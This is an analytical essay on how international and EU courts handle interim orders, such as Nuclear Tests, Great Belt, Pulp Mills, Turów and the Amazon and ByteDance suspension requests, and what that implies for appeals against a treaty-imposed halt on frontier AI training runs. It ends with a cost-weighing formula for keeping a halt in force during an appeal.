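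France then ran two more series of tests, in the summers of 1973 and 1974. Australia reported them to the Court and said it had recorded fallout from both, according to the judgment of the International Court of Justice (1974). Meanwhile, French engineers had learned to test underground, and the government announced that its atmospheric tests were over. In December 1974 the Court held that these public statements bound France, so there was nothing left to decide.

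France continued the tests for about fifteen months after the order, until it no longer needed them. A government determined to finish a model could do the same, and in the opening example it would need about 65 days. In 1973 France could still argue that interim orders were only advisory, but no state can argue this since *LaGrand*.

### Building at one's own risk

In 1991 Denmark was planning a bridge across the Great Belt, one of the straits that connect the Baltic to the open sea. Ships taller than 65 metres would not fit underneath. Finnish shipyards built drill ships and oil rigs above that height, and Finland asked the ICJ to stop the construction work that would block them.

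In *Passage through the Great Belt (Finland v. Denmark)* (1991), the International Court of Justice unanimously refused Finland's request for an interim order. Denmark had given an assurance that nothing would physically obstruct the strait before the end of 1994, and the Court expected to give judgment by then. An earlier obstruction might have justified an order, even if the drilling rigs could have taken another route or been partly dismantled to pass under the bridge.

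Denmark had also argued that if it lost, it should only have to pay damages, because altering the bridge would be too expensive. The Court refused to limit the remedy in advance. It said that judges could in principle order a state to stop, modify or dismantle unlawful works. Nothing Denmark built during the case could improve its legal position, and the Court left it to decide whether to delay or change the project with that risk in mind.

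The Court relied on the same principle fifteen years later, when Uruguay authorised two pulp mills on a river it shares with Argentina. Argentina argued that under a 1975 treaty nobody could build the mills until both states agreed or the Court had ruled. It also pointed out that the mills would open before the judgment, which made its argument about timing stronger than Finland's. The Court still refused Argentina's request for an interim order, by fourteen votes to one.

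In *Pulp Mills* (2006), the International Court of Justice declined to order Uruguay to stop building two mills while the case was pending. The Court said it could still remedy any breach of the consultation rules in its final judgment. It found that Argentina had not shown that construction itself did irreparable damage, and that pollution was not imminent because neither mill would open for at least a year. It also said that by continuing to build, Uruguay "necessarily bears all risks" of a later ruling against it. Argentina remained free to make a new request if the facts changed.

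In both cases the risk to the builder turned out to be small. Denmark paid Finland 90 million kroner to settle in 1992, and the Court then closed the case with its *Order Discontinuing the Proceedings in Case concerning Passage through the Great Belt* (1993). The bridge opened in 1998 with the planned clearance. One of the Uruguayan mills moved to another site, and the other opened in November 2007. In 2010 the Court found that Uruguay had broken the consultation rules but had not unlawfully polluted the river. It declined to order Uruguay to dismantle the mill and treated the finding of a breach as a sufficient remedy.

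A treaty could warn developers that they train at their own risk during an appeal. That warning would probably deter them less than it should have deterred Denmark or Uruguay, because a copy of a model is much easier to hide than a mill.

### The law-of-the-sea tribunal

Article 290 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets judges order provisional measures to preserve the parties' rights, as the ICJ can, but also to prevent "serious harm to the marine environment". Article 290 requires states to comply promptly, so there has never been an argument like the one in *LaGrand* about whether the orders bind. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) can also make an urgent order in a dispute going to arbitration, before the arbitrators are appointed. The Chicago Convention has nothing similar for the roughly four months it can take to set up an arbitral tribunal.

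The tribunal used both powers in the *Southern Bluefin Tuna* cases of 1999. Australia, New Zealand and Japan had agreed on catch limits for the species, whose numbers were at a historic low. In 1998 Japan began catching more than its share under what it called an experimental fishing programme, which it said would show whether the stock was recovering. Australia and New Zealand thought the programme endangered the stock.

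The judges said they could not conclusively assess the scientific evidence, but they thought the uncertainty was a reason for the three states to act with "prudence and caution". On 27 August 1999, 28 days after the request, they ordered each state to keep to its last agreed catch limit. Japan could continue its experimental fishing only if the other two states consented or if it counted the catch against its own limit.

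Once appointed, the arbitrators decided in August 2000 that they had no jurisdiction and revoked the order, which had restrained Japan for almost a year. A developer might similarly lose a year to a halt and never learn whether the trigger finding was correct.

The order in the dispute between Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire was a compromise. Both states claimed an area of seabed where Ghana had licensed oil companies, and in February 2015 Côte d'Ivoire asked a special chamber of the tribunal to stop all of Ghana's oil activities there. The order, quoted in a press release from ITLOS (2015), told Ghana to ensure that "no new drilling" took place in the disputed area, but Ghana could keep working on the wells it had already drilled. Ghana also had to monitor its activities closely and prevent anyone from using unpublished information from them to Côte d'Ivoire's disadvantage.

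The chamber reasoned that drilling would permanently change the seabed in a way that money could not fully make up for. But stopping all work would have imposed heavy losses on Ghana and its companies, and neglected equipment might have deteriorated and polluted the sea. Thomas Mensah, the judge Ghana had appointed, wrote that the order took account of both sides' rights, according to The Business Analyst's *…As Côte d'Ivoire fails to Halt Next Project* (2015).

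The order had little effect on the main oil project at first. Tullow Oil's *Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire Maritime Boundary Arbitration Update* (2015) reported that the project was more than 55% complete and on schedule, with all ten wells needed for first oil already drilled. But the order stopped Ghana from drilling further wells for 29 months, until September 2017, when the chamber drew a boundary close to the one Ghana had argued for.

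### Appeals at the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and similar offences. Under Article 82(3) of its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, an appeal against a decision made before the verdict does not suspend that decision unless the appeal judges order a suspension at the appellant's request. The judges usually consider whether carrying out the decision would create an irreversible situation, have consequences that would be very difficult to correct, or defeat the purpose of the appeal.

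In July 2008, for example, trial judges ordered the release of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, because they thought withheld evidence had made a fair trial impossible. Since he might not return once freed, they kept him in custody for five days so the prosecutor could appeal, and then until the appeal judges ruled on any request to suspend the release. The appeal judges suspended the release on the fifth day and overturned the order in October. Lubanga was therefore still available to stand trial, and the court convicted him in 2012.

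The Philippines failed the same test in March 2023. It had appealed against a decision that let the prosecutor resume investigating killings in its campaign against drugs, and had asked the appeal judges to pause the investigation during the appeal. They refused because the government had not explained what irreversible harm the investigation would do.

The ICC's test would usually keep training stopped, whichever side appealed. A state appealing against a halt would have to show that obeying it for a year was irreversible, even though the developer could restart from the saved model. A rival appealing against a decision to lift the halt could argue that the model might be finished before the ruling, which would defeat the purpose of the appeal. The treaty could delay any resumption for a few days to give the rival time to ask for a stay, just as the trial judges delayed Lubanga's release.

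### A request to resume training

If the halt is in force and the developer's government asks the ICJ to let the four-month run continue, the government could claim a plausible right, since the treaty presumably allows training that is not dangerous. It could also point out that the developer's lead shrinks every week.

A state asking the court to suspend the halt would have more trouble showing irreparable harm, because later payment could cover the cost of idle chips. Uruguay told the ICJ that stopping construction of two mills would cost the companies so much that both projects might collapse, and that this would irreparably damage its right to develop its economy. The Court refused to stop construction for other reasons, so it never had to decide whether that harm was enough.

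Even if the Court accepted that losing a lead was irreparable harm, an order letting training resume would give the government everything it wanted from the appeal. The developer would finish training about ten months before the judgment, and the halt could no longer benefit the other states. The ICJ does not grant provisional measures that amount to a final judgment, so it would probably refuse.

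The government might do better to ask for an order like Ghana's, which would let the developer finish this run as long as it starts no new ones. It would argue that a half-finished run resembles an oilfield whose wells are already in place. I think this comparison is wrong, though I see its appeal.

The chamber banned new drilling, which would have permanently changed the seabed. The equivalent for AI is further training, even in a run that has already begun, and the equivalent of the finished wells is the model saved on the day of the halt. An order like Ghana's would therefore let the developer store and test that model but not train it further. Ghana's argument about neglected equipment would not help the developer, because a saved model does not deteriorate in storage. The order to protect unpublished information would also be worth copying, because a developer could otherwise use what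 it learned from the halted run to speed up another one.

### A request to stop training

If the training run continues, either because the treaty suspends the halt during an appeal or because the government ignores the halt, other states could ask the ICJ to order the run stopped. They would have a good chance under the 1973 standard, which required only a possibility of irreparable damage, because a reasoned trigger finding would show more than that. Today's judges would require a real and imminent risk of such damage.

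The developer's government would rely on *Pulp Mills* to argue that training a model is like building a mill and releasing the model is like running it, so any danger is months away. It might also promise not to release the model before the judgment, as Denmark promised not to block the strait. This response would be strong if the halting body feared misuse by the public, but weak if it feared that someone would steal the weights or that the system would act dangerously during training.

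Drafters could settle much of this in advance. The decision in *Great Belt* depended on when the bridge would interfere with the right Finland claimed. If the AI treaty gave every member a right to have halted training runs stay halted, further training would interfere with that right from the first day. Argentina claimed a similar right, but the judges thought they could remedy a breach later, so the treaty should also state that continued training counts as irreparable harm. A clause modelled on Article 290 would also let judges act to prevent serious harm from an AI system without tying that harm to one state's rights.

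The remaining difficulty is speed. The table compares the time each court took to decide with the developer's last 65 days of training, assuming the other states file their request on the day training resumes.

| Case | Days from request to decision | Share of the remaining training done by then |
|---|---|---|
| *LaGrand* (1999) | About 1 | About 2% |
| Ukraine against Russia (2022) | 18 | 28% |
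| *Southern Bluefin Tuna* (1999) | 28 | 43% |
| South Africa against Israel (first order, 2024) | 28 | 43% |
| *Nuclear Tests* (1973) | 44 | 68% |
| Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire (2015) | 57 | 88% |
| *Great Belt* (1991) | 67 | All of it |
| *Pulp Mills* (2006) | 70 | All of it |

The ICJ gives requests for interim orders priority over its other work, and *LaGrand* shows that it can issue one overnight. But that case had a fixed execution date and few disputed facts. While a request is pending, the Court's president can call on both states to act so that any later order can still take effect. A treaty could turn that call into a duty, so that training stays stopped from the day of the request until the judges rule on it.

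### Consent, standing and evidence

The ICJ can hear a case only if the states involved have consented, in a treaty or a general declaration. The United States ended its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction in 1986, and the People's Republic of China has never made such a declaration, so neither could take the other to the ICJ over a training run unless the AI treaty provided for it. The MIRI draft sends disputes to its own Executive Council instead. Even a treaty that named the Court might exclude national defence, as France's declaration did, and a government could then describe its largest training runs as military.

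Only states can be parties before the ICJ, so neither a developer nor the halting body could sue or be sued there. A halted state would have to sue another state, perhaps one enforcing the halt through sanctions, and the resulting order would bind only those two states. The halt would remain in force for everyone else. To avoid this, the treaty would need to create a direct appeal against the halting body's decisions, as the Chicago Convention does for decisions of the ICAO Council.

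The law of the sea shows how a treaty could give companies a hearing. The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. A company with a mining contract can bring certain disputes with the Authority before a special chamber of ITLOS, which can order provisional measures. The Authority generally cannot suspend a company's rights as a penalty until the company has had a reasonable opportunity to challenge the decision in court. It can, however, issue emergency orders without this wait to prevent serious harm to the marine environment, including orders to stop operations.

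That is close to the American aviation rule, except that it is in an international treaty and the claimant is a company. However, the chamber may not replace the Authority's discretion with its own. A developer with the same right of appeal could argue that the halting body had exceeded its powers or broken the treaty, but might have little chance of getting judges to reconsider how dangerous its model was.

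Judges would also need evidence that the developer, the halting body or a government might want to keep secret. In *Nuclear Tests*, France withheld the details of its programme, and the Court later regretted that it had to proceed without French evidence or arguments. The Court could still consult more than a decade of reports by a UN scientific committee. For a single training run, the only comparable record might be the halting body's own test results, which the appeal disputes. The ICJ can appoint experts, but it rarely does, and an interim request leaves them little time.

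ITLOS found a better arrangement in 2003, when Malaysia asked it to stop Singapore from reclaiming land in the strait between them. The judges let the work continue, but told Singapore not to proceed in any way that might cause irreparable harm. They also told the two states to set up a group of independent experts to study the effects within a year. The experts reported, and the states settled in 2005. A year is too long for a training dispute, and if the run continued during the study, it would finish before the experts did. But a treaty could appoint such a group before any dispute arose, give it access to the developer's systems, and have it report to the judges within days while the halt remained in force.

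## Suspension orders by the EU courts

Only a government could challenge a training halt at the ICJ, but in the EU a company can ask a court to suspend an order that a regulator has addressed to it. The judge explicitly weighs the company's loss against the public interest, so the EU cases are a good guide to how a halted developer would fare. Most of the companies in the main cases failed to win a suspension. EU judges have also used their interim powers to impose a halt, ordering a state to stop mining coal.

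### The three conditions

Under *Article 278* of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU (EUR-Lex, 2016), bringing an action does not suspend the contested act, but the Court may suspend it if circumstances require. *Article 279* (EUR-Lex, 2016) also lets the Court order any other necessary interim measure. EU judges presume that the acts of EU institutions are lawful, so they suspend them only exceptionally.

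The General Court in Luxembourg hears most cases that companies bring, while the Court of Justice, also in Luxembourg, hears appeals from the General Court and disputes between member states. At each court, a single judge decides on suspension. At the General Court this is the President, not the chamber that will hear the case, according to LexBlog. At the Court of Justice it is usually the Vice-President.

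The President set out the conditions in the General Court's *Amazon Services Europe v Commission* (2023):

- The applicant needs an arguable case, which lawyers call a prima facie case. At least one of its legal arguments must not look unfounded at first sight.
- The matter must be urgent, meaning that the applicant would probably suffer serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment.
- The balance of interests must favour suspension.

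An application must meet all of these conditions. The first is easy to meet, because a difficult question that needs detailed examination is enough, and a developer disputing a trigger finding could almost always raise one. Urgency is much harder to show. Only the applicant's own harm counts at that stage, so a developer could not rely on its customers' losses until the judge reached the balance of interests. It would also have to put its evidence in the application itself. Amazon repeatedly referred the President to an expert report in an annex, but he refused to let the report fill gaps in the application.

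The judge weighs the interests by asking whether annulling the act later could reverse the effects of enforcing it now, and whether suspending the act would defeat its purpose if the court later upheld it. A judge applying this test would probably leave the halt in force, because a halted developer can resume training later, whereas nobody can undo the training of a finished model.

The procedure is too slow for the four-month run in the opening example, where the developer has about 65 days of training left. The President took 83 days to rule on Amazon's application and 81 days to rule on a later one from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

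While an application for suspension is pending, the President can make a provisional order, if necessary before the other side has replied. Amazon got one 22 days after it applied, by which time the European Commission, the EU's executive, had replied. The order lasted 61 days, until the President ruled on the application. A provisional order like this against a training halt would let the developer almost finish the model before any judge had decided whether suspending the halt was justified. A treaty that copies this power could limit it to orders that keep training stopped.

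Companies and other applicants sometimes win suspension orders. Lexgo's *EU General Court suspends State aid recovery* describes a Spanish football club that did not have to repay about €4.1 million in public aid while its case continued. *The availability of interim measures before the General Court*, an article in the *Common Market Law Review*, describes the recent case law as more flexible, though the digital cases of 2024 suggest that this flexibility has limits.

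### Why lost money rarely counts

EU judges do not normally regard financial loss as irreparable, since a company that loses sales because of an unlawful EU order can, at least in theory, later sue the EU for damages. This applies even though the damages claim might fail. In *Commission v Amazon Services Europe* (2024), the Vice-President of the Court of Justice explained that interim proceedings are not meant to remove that uncertainty.

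The judges make exceptions in these situations:

- The loss would threaten the company's survival before the judgment. The judge looks at the whole corporate group, so a subsidiary with a rich parent will struggle to show this.
- The company would lose a large market share, and structural or legal obstacles would prevent it from winning back a significant part of it.
- Nobody could put a figure on the loss. This can happen when a company has to publish business secrets, because it could never find out who had read them and what they had done with them.

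An applicant can easily undermine its argument that a loss is unquantifiable by estimating the loss. Amazon said it could not quantify the harm from one of its new duties, but also estimated it at between $500 million and $3.8 billion. The President concluded from the estimate that the harm was quantifiable. ByteDance made the same mistake a few months later.

A start-up with a single model could claim that a year-long halt would bankrupt it, but Google could not. The EU test would therefore give more protection to a financially weak developer, even if its model were more dangerous. A rich developer that feared losing its lead would have to argue that it would lose market share and explain why it could never recover it. It might show, for example, that its customers were rebuilding their software around a competitor's model and could not easily switch back. Losing a year would probably not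 be enough without such evidence.

### Pfizer and the antibiotic in animal feed

In December 1998 the Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the member states, banned four antibiotics that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. One was virginiamycin, which only Pfizer produced, at a factory in Rixensart, Belgium. The Council feared that bacteria in farm animals would become resistant to the drug and spread to people, and that related antibiotics doctors used to treat serious infections might then stop working.

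Scientists disagreed about the danger of virginiamycin. Denmark had already banned the drug and sent the Commission its evidence. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition studied that evidence in 1998 and concluded that the drug posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. The Council banned it anyway, as a precaution, while research continued.

Pfizer and Alpharma, which each made one of the four antibiotics, asked the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) to suspend the ban. The court's President refused both requests on 30 June 1999, the day before the deadline for the ban to take effect. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The President of the Court of First Instance rules that economic interests* (1999) gives his reasons.

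He accepted that the companies had raised a serious question about when authorities may ban a product as a precaution, and left it for the full hearing. But he did not think the matter was urgent. Pfizer and Alpharma could still sell the drugs outside the EU, and neither had shown that it would have to close a factory. The Council was also due to re-examine the ban before the end of 2000.

That was enough to reject the requests, but the President also weighed the interests. Without trying to settle the scientific dispute, he concluded that the evidence could not rule out that resistant bacteria might pass from animals to people, with very serious consequences if they did. He held that public health had to come before the companies' economic interests. According to Times Higher Education, the President of the Court of Justice upheld one of the two refusals, that of Pfizer's request, on appeal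 in November 1999.

The Court of First Instance rejected all of Pfizer's claims in its final judgment of 11 September 2002, according to the UN Environment Programme's summary. The judges held that the Council did not have to wait for proof of harm before banning a product, but needed some scientific evidence and could not act on a purely hypothetical risk. The Council could depart from its own committee's opinion if it gave reasons of comparable scientific quality. By the time of the judgment, virginiamycin had been off the EU market for more than three years, and Pfizer could not have recovered that time even if it had won.

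A halting body that gave reasons for its trigger finding could rely on the 1999 order to keep its halt in force, because the President required only that he could not rule out a serious risk. The 2002 judgment is more demanding. Under it, a developer could argue that the risk was hypothetical if the halting body simply called a system "worrisome", as the MIRI draft would allow, or if it overruled its own technical staff without explaining why they were wrong.

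The developer would also have a better argument on urgency than Pfizer had, because an international halt would stop the training run everywhere, whereas Pfizer lost one market. But a halt with an early review date would be harder to challenge, since the President counted the planned review against the two companies.

### Amazon and ByteDance

In April 2023 the Commission designated Amazon's online shop a "very large online platform" under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online services. The designation meant Amazon would have to let customers turn off recommendations based on their personal profiles and publish a searchable archive of its advertisements, showing who paid for each one, whom it targeted and how many people it reached.

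In July, Amazon asked for both duties to be suspended. In September, the President refused to suspend the first, partly because Amazon could explain the benefits of its recommendations and customers might not turn them off. He partly suspended the second. Amazon had to compile the archive but did not have to publish it, because publication would reveal business secrets and winning the case later could not undo that. A similar division could be useful in a dispute over a training halt, where a reviewing body could require the developer to hand over its test results while the body decided whether anyone else should see them.

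The Commission appealed, and in March 2024 the Vice-President of the Court of Justice set the suspension aside on procedural grounds. The President had asked Amazon to explain why the information was confidential, relied heavily on the answer, and refused to let the Commission respond to it. A judge may skip a hearing in an urgent case, but may not decide the case on arguments that one side had no chance to answer. An AI dispute would be even more urgent, so the treaty could give each side a fixed time to respond, perhaps two days, instead of leaving this to the judges.

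The Vice-President then ruled on Amazon's application himself. He agreed that publication would probably cause Amazon serious and irreparable harm, but refused to suspend the duty. If Amazon won the case, it could still benefit by no longer publishing details of new advertisements. Advertising brought in only 7% of its revenue, and the archive did not threaten its survival or long-term development. A suspension might also delay the aims of the new law for several years.

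Amazon had argued that a suspension would merely preserve the status quo. The Vice-President disagreed, because the other very large platforms had to publish their archives and Amazon alone would be exempt. The same objection would apply with more force to a halt on a whole class of AI systems, because a developer granted a suspension could train while its competitors waited.

Without the court's orders, Amazon would have had to publish the archive from late August 2023. The orders delayed this by about seven months, until the Vice-President ruled against Amazon, and the General Court dismissed its main case in November 2025. The delay did limited damage, and Amazon could still publish an archive afterwards. A developer could finish the rest of the four-month run in less than a third of that time.

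ByteDance's case was closer to a dispute over a technological lead. The Commission had designated it a "gatekeeper" under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that limits the power of the largest digital companies. ByteDance said one of its new duties would stop it from using TikTok's data to enter an emerging market, and that larger competitors would permanently take that market during the court case. It called the possible harm "existential". The General Court (2024) omitted the market's name from its order as confidential.

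The President rejected the request on 9 February 2024. ByteDance had supplied almost no figures and had not shown that it would be unable to make up the delay later. The law allowed it to combine users' data with their consent, and it had simply assumed that most would refuse. It had also never asked the Commission for the temporary exemption that the law offers companies whose economic viability is at risk.

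ByteDance also feared that its business secrets would be disclosed, because it had to give the Commission an audited description of how it profiles users. The President replied that Commission officials must keep such information confidential, and that the company could leave secrets out of the summary it published. A developer that refused to show its systems to a reviewing body would probably get the same answer if the treaty bound the reviewers to secrecy.

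The General Court agreed to hear ByteDance's case under an expedited procedure. It dismissed the case on 17 July 2024, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2024). That was eight months after ByteDance filed it, twice the length of the four-month training run.

### The order to stop mining at Turów

Turów is a lignite (brown coal) mine in Poland, near the borders with Germany and the Czech Republic. In March 2020 the Polish climate minister allowed mining to continue for six more years without an environmental assessment. Groundwater was draining from Czech territory towards the mine, and the Czech government feared for the drinking water of nearby towns. It took Poland to the Court of Justice in February 2021 and asked the court to stop the mining immediately.

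The Vice-President ordered the stop on 21 May, 84 days after the Czech Republic filed its case. She applied the same three conditions as in the company cases, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Poland must immediately cease lignite extraction activities in the Turów mine* (2021). Poland had arguably broken EU law by skipping the assessment. Damage to the environment and human health is usually irreversible, and a later judgment could not restore the lost groundwater. Poland was building an underground barrier to reduce the damage, but would not finish it until 2023.

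Poland replied that the nearby power station would have to shut down permanently, but it offered too little evidence. It also argued that jobs would be lost, which the Vice-President regarded mainly as financial harm that money could compensate. The same rule had counted against Pfizer when it was the applicant, and here it weakened Poland's defence. A government defending a training run would face the same difficulty if it relied on the cost of idle chips and cancelled contracts.

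Poland kept mining, and on 7 June the Czech Republic asked for a penalty of €5 million a day. On 20 September the Vice-President set the penalty at €500,000 a day and rejected Poland's request to lift the original order, according to EU Reporter (2021). Mining still continued. In February 2022 the two governments settled, with Poland agreeing to pay €45 million in compensation, build the barrier and fund local environmental projects, according to Notes from Poland's *EU court rejects Poland's complaint over unpaid coal mine fines* (2024).

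The penalty had by then run for 137 days and reached €68.5 million. Poland refused to pay, so the Commission deducted the money from EU funds due to Poland. Poland argued that the settlement had cancelled the debt from the beginning. Juliane Kokott, an Advocate General who advises the Court of Justice, agreed with Poland in July 2025, according to MLex's *Poland should win appeal of fine for Turów lignite mining* (2025). But the Court dismissed the appeal in January 2026, holding that a judge can lift such a penalty only for the future and that the parties cannot erase what is already due, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice dismisses Poland's appeal* (2026).

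That ruling would be useful in an AI treaty. If two governments could cancel accumulated penalties by settling, a state could finish training its model first and then negotiate the penalties away.

The size and timing of the penalty are less encouraging. Poland mined for 122 days after the order before it owed anything. A developer with 65 days of training left could have finished in little more than half that time. Even if the penalty had started on the first day, it would have totaled €32.5 million over those 65 days. By comparison, the maximum penalty under the AI Kill Switch Act is $20 million a day. A government that wanted the model badly enough would accept €32.5 million as part of the price.

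The Commission could at least collect the money by deducting it from the large sums it pays to Poland every year. An international halting body would make no such payments. A treaty could give it another way to collect by requiring each state to lodge security when it joined.

### When a restriction loses at first instance

The courts might refuse every request to suspend a halt and then rule against it in the first full judgment. If the halting body appealed, the treaty would need to specify whether the halt stayed in force during that appeal. Under EU law, this depends on the kind of act.

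A regulation is an EU act that applies generally, like the ban on the four antibiotics. Under Article 60 of the Court's Statute, the General Court's annulment of a regulation does not take effect until the time for an appeal has run out, a little over two months. If someone appeals in time, the annulment takes effect only if the Court of Justice dismisses the appeal. The company that won can ask for interim relief in the meantime. Article 60 does not delay the annulment of a decision, which is an act addressed to particular people or companies.

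| Result at first instance | Restriction in a regulation | Restriction in a decision |
|---|---|---|
| The company loses and appeals | Stays in force | Stays in force |
| The company wins, and the time for an appeal is still running | Stays in force | Ends at once |
| The company wins, and the institution appeals | Stays in force until the appeal fails | Ends unless a judge keeps it in force |

If an AI treaty copied this distinction, a halt on a whole class of systems would probably count as a regulation, and a halt on a single developer as a decision. A developer halted by a decision could restart as soon as it won at first instance, while developers under a general halt would have to wait for the appeal to end. This makes little sense for AI, because the most dangerous training run may be one that a single developer was ordered to halt. Drafters could base the rule on how dangerous the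 training is instead of how many developers the halt affects.

A court can also annul a restriction but keep it in force for a limited time. The Court of Justice did this in *Kadi*. The UN Security Council had put Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people it linked to al-Qaeda, and in 2001 an EU regulation froze his assets. Nobody told him what the evidence was. On 3 September 2008 the Court annulled the regulation as far as it concerned him, because the EU had violated his rights to a hearing and to effective judicial review.

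But the judges left the freeze in place for up to three months. If it had ended that day, Kadi could have moved his money before the EU could correct its procedure. The judges had also not decided whether he had financed terrorism, so the freeze might still turn out to be justified. The Commission then sent him a summary of the reasons, considered his comments, and listed him again on 28 November.

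Kadi challenged the new listing, and the General Court annulled it in September 2010. This time Article 60 applied, so his assets stayed frozen while the EU institutions and the United Kingdom appealed. He regained the use of his money two years after the judgment, when the UN took him off its list in October 2012 and the EU did the same a few days later. The Court of Justice rejected the appeals in July 2013.

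The first judgment is a better model for a training halt than the second. If judges annul a halt only because the procedure was faulty, they can avoid a gap like the one between the two American drilling moratoriums by extending the halt briefly while the halting body repeats the procedure. A three-month extension would be too long for the four-month run, but two weeks might be enough if the tests already exist. If the judges annul the halt because the tests were wrong, there is less reason for an extension. The halting body could still ask a higher court to keep training stopped, but it would have to show why its appeal is likely to succeed.

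### The Commission's power to withdraw AI models

A provider could use the same rules to challenge measures the Commission takes against general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request a provider to comply with its duties or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable models, the Commission may also request steps to reduce it. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 93* dates the power from 2 August 2026. For models on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

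The EU courts can annul only acts with binding effects. They would probably treat the Commission's "request" as binding, although the word sounds voluntary, because the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. The AI Act has no rule of its own on suspension during a court case, so Article 278 TFEU applies. The provider would have to keep the model off the market unless the President of the General Court suspended the request.

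The provider would normally get a hearing first. The Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, gives model providers the procedural rights in an older EU product safety law. That law allows a company at least ten working days to comment before an authority acts, except in urgent cases. The Commission may also open a "structured dialogue" with the provider and make the provider's promises binding instead of ordering a withdrawal. This dialogue resembles the talks over Fable 5, except that the AI Act sets out the procedure in advance.

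The Commission's new implementing regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026 and covers evaluations of models and proceedings that may end in a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. But it sets no timetable for a request to withdraw a model.

Suppose the Commission asked an American developer to withdraw its best model, and the developer applied for a suspension. Its lawyers could easily find an arguable point in the evaluation. On urgency, the Pfizer order would count against them, because the developer could still sell the model outside the EU. Their best answer would be that a leading model can become outdated within months, so nobody would want it by the time the developer won, a year or two later. ByteDance failed to show that it could not make up a delay, but an AI developer might be able to show this with sales figures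 from its earlier models. On the balance of interests, the Commission would then argue that safety comes before revenue, as the judges held in Pfizer's case.

Article 93 does not mention training and would not clearly cover the four-month training run. A developer cannot withdraw or recall a half-trained model that it has never put on the market. The Commission might argue that pausing training is a way to reduce systemic risk, particularly if the developer was continuing to train a model already on sale, and the wording allows that argument.

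A request under Article 93 would also be addressed to one provider, so it would lack the protection that Article 60 gives to regulations. If the General Court annulled the request, the provider could put the model back on sale the same day. The Commission would have to appeal and persuade the Vice-President of the Court of Justice to restore the restriction, and customers could use the model in the meantime. If the provider had released the weights, restoring the restriction would achieve very little.

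## Weighing a wrongful halt against a wrongful resumption

Judges who weigh the interests on each side rarely explain how much weight they give each one. In 1986 an American federal appeals court reduced the comparison to a short formula. Drafters can use it to work out how dangerous an AI system must be before a halt should stay in force during an appeal.

The case concerned surgical staplers. Hospital Products, a small manufacturer close to insolvency, tried to end its contract with its US distributor, American Hospital Supply. The distributor sued, and a judge ordered the manufacturer to honour the contract until the trial. That order could help push the manufacturer into bankruptcy. Without it, the distributor might have struggled to sell its stock of staplers, worth between $10 million and almost $30 million, and the manufacturer would have had no money to pay damages.

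The appeals court upheld the order by two votes to one. Writing for the majority, Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, reasoned that a judge who must act on an incomplete record should choose the course that minimises the cost of being wrong. The judge should grant the order only if

P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the chance that the plaintiff wins at trial. Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the order, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. Each side of the formula multiplies the harm from a mistake by the chance of making it. Harm to third parties also counts on whichever side it falls.

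The reasoning comes from *The Standard for Preliminary Injunctions* (1978), by the law professor John Leubsdorf. Mullenix (1987), in *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure*, reproduces his main example. A man on welfare claims an extra $20 a month, which is worth $32 to him because it would let him buy food in bulk. The judgment is five months away, so wrongly ordering the payments until then would cost the welfare agency $100, and wrongly refusing them would cost him $160. Neither could recover the money later. He has a 40% chance of winning, so the expected loss is $60 (60% of $100) if the judge orders the payments and $64 (40% of $160) if the judge refuses. The judge should therefore order them, even though the agency will probably win.

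### The formula applied to a training halt

For an appeal against a halt, let p be the chance that the reviewing body reverses the halt, and C the cost of the halt during the appeal. Let H be the size of the harm that the halting body fears, and q the chance that resumed training causes that harm if the trigger finding is sound. The halt should stay in force if

(1 − p) × q × H > p × C

The left side is the expected harm from a wrongful resumption, and the right side is the expected harm from a wrongful halt. Posner's formula has no q, but an AI version needs one because a developer might finish training a dangerous model without anything going wrong. Only the danger added by training during the appeal counts towards q. If a rival is about to finish an equally dangerous model, much of the harm might happen anyway, so q is lower.

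The figures in this example are invented. A halt leaves 100,000 chips idle for 60 days at $2 per chip per hour, which costs $288 million. The developer also loses $2 billion because its competitors catch up, so C is about $2.29 billion. The number of chips is realistic, since OpenAI used more than 100,000 to train its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

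If the halt has a 30% chance of reversal, the expected cost of a wrongful halt is 30% of $2.29 billion, or $686 million. The halt should stay in force if 0.7 × q × H exceeds that amount, which requires q × H to be more than about $980 million. The break-even q is about 0.1% for a harm (H) of $1 trillion and about 10% for a harm of $10 billion.

| Chance of reversal (p) | Break-even q if H is $1 trillion | Break-even q if H is $10 billion |
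|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03% | 2.5% |
| 30% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 23% |
| 70% | 0.5% | 53% |
| 90% | 2% | None: the halt should be suspended even if the harm is certain |

A halt can therefore be worth keeping during the appeal even if it will probably be reversed, just as Leubsdorf's judge should order payments to a man who will probably lose. But if the harm were $10 billion, the halting body would need strong evidence of danger once the appeal looked likely to succeed.

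A longer appeal also raises the break-even q. If costs grew in proportion to time, a year-long halt would cost about $13.9 billion. At a 30% chance of reversal, the break-even q would then rise to about 0.6% for the trillion-dollar harm and 60% for the smaller one. A sixty-day deadline like the one in American aviation law therefore makes keeping a halt in force much easier to justify.

Applying the halt to everyone would also lower the break-even q, to about 0.01% for the larger harm and 1.2% for the smaller one. Competitors would have to stop too, so the developer would keep its lead and lose only the $288 million in idle chips.

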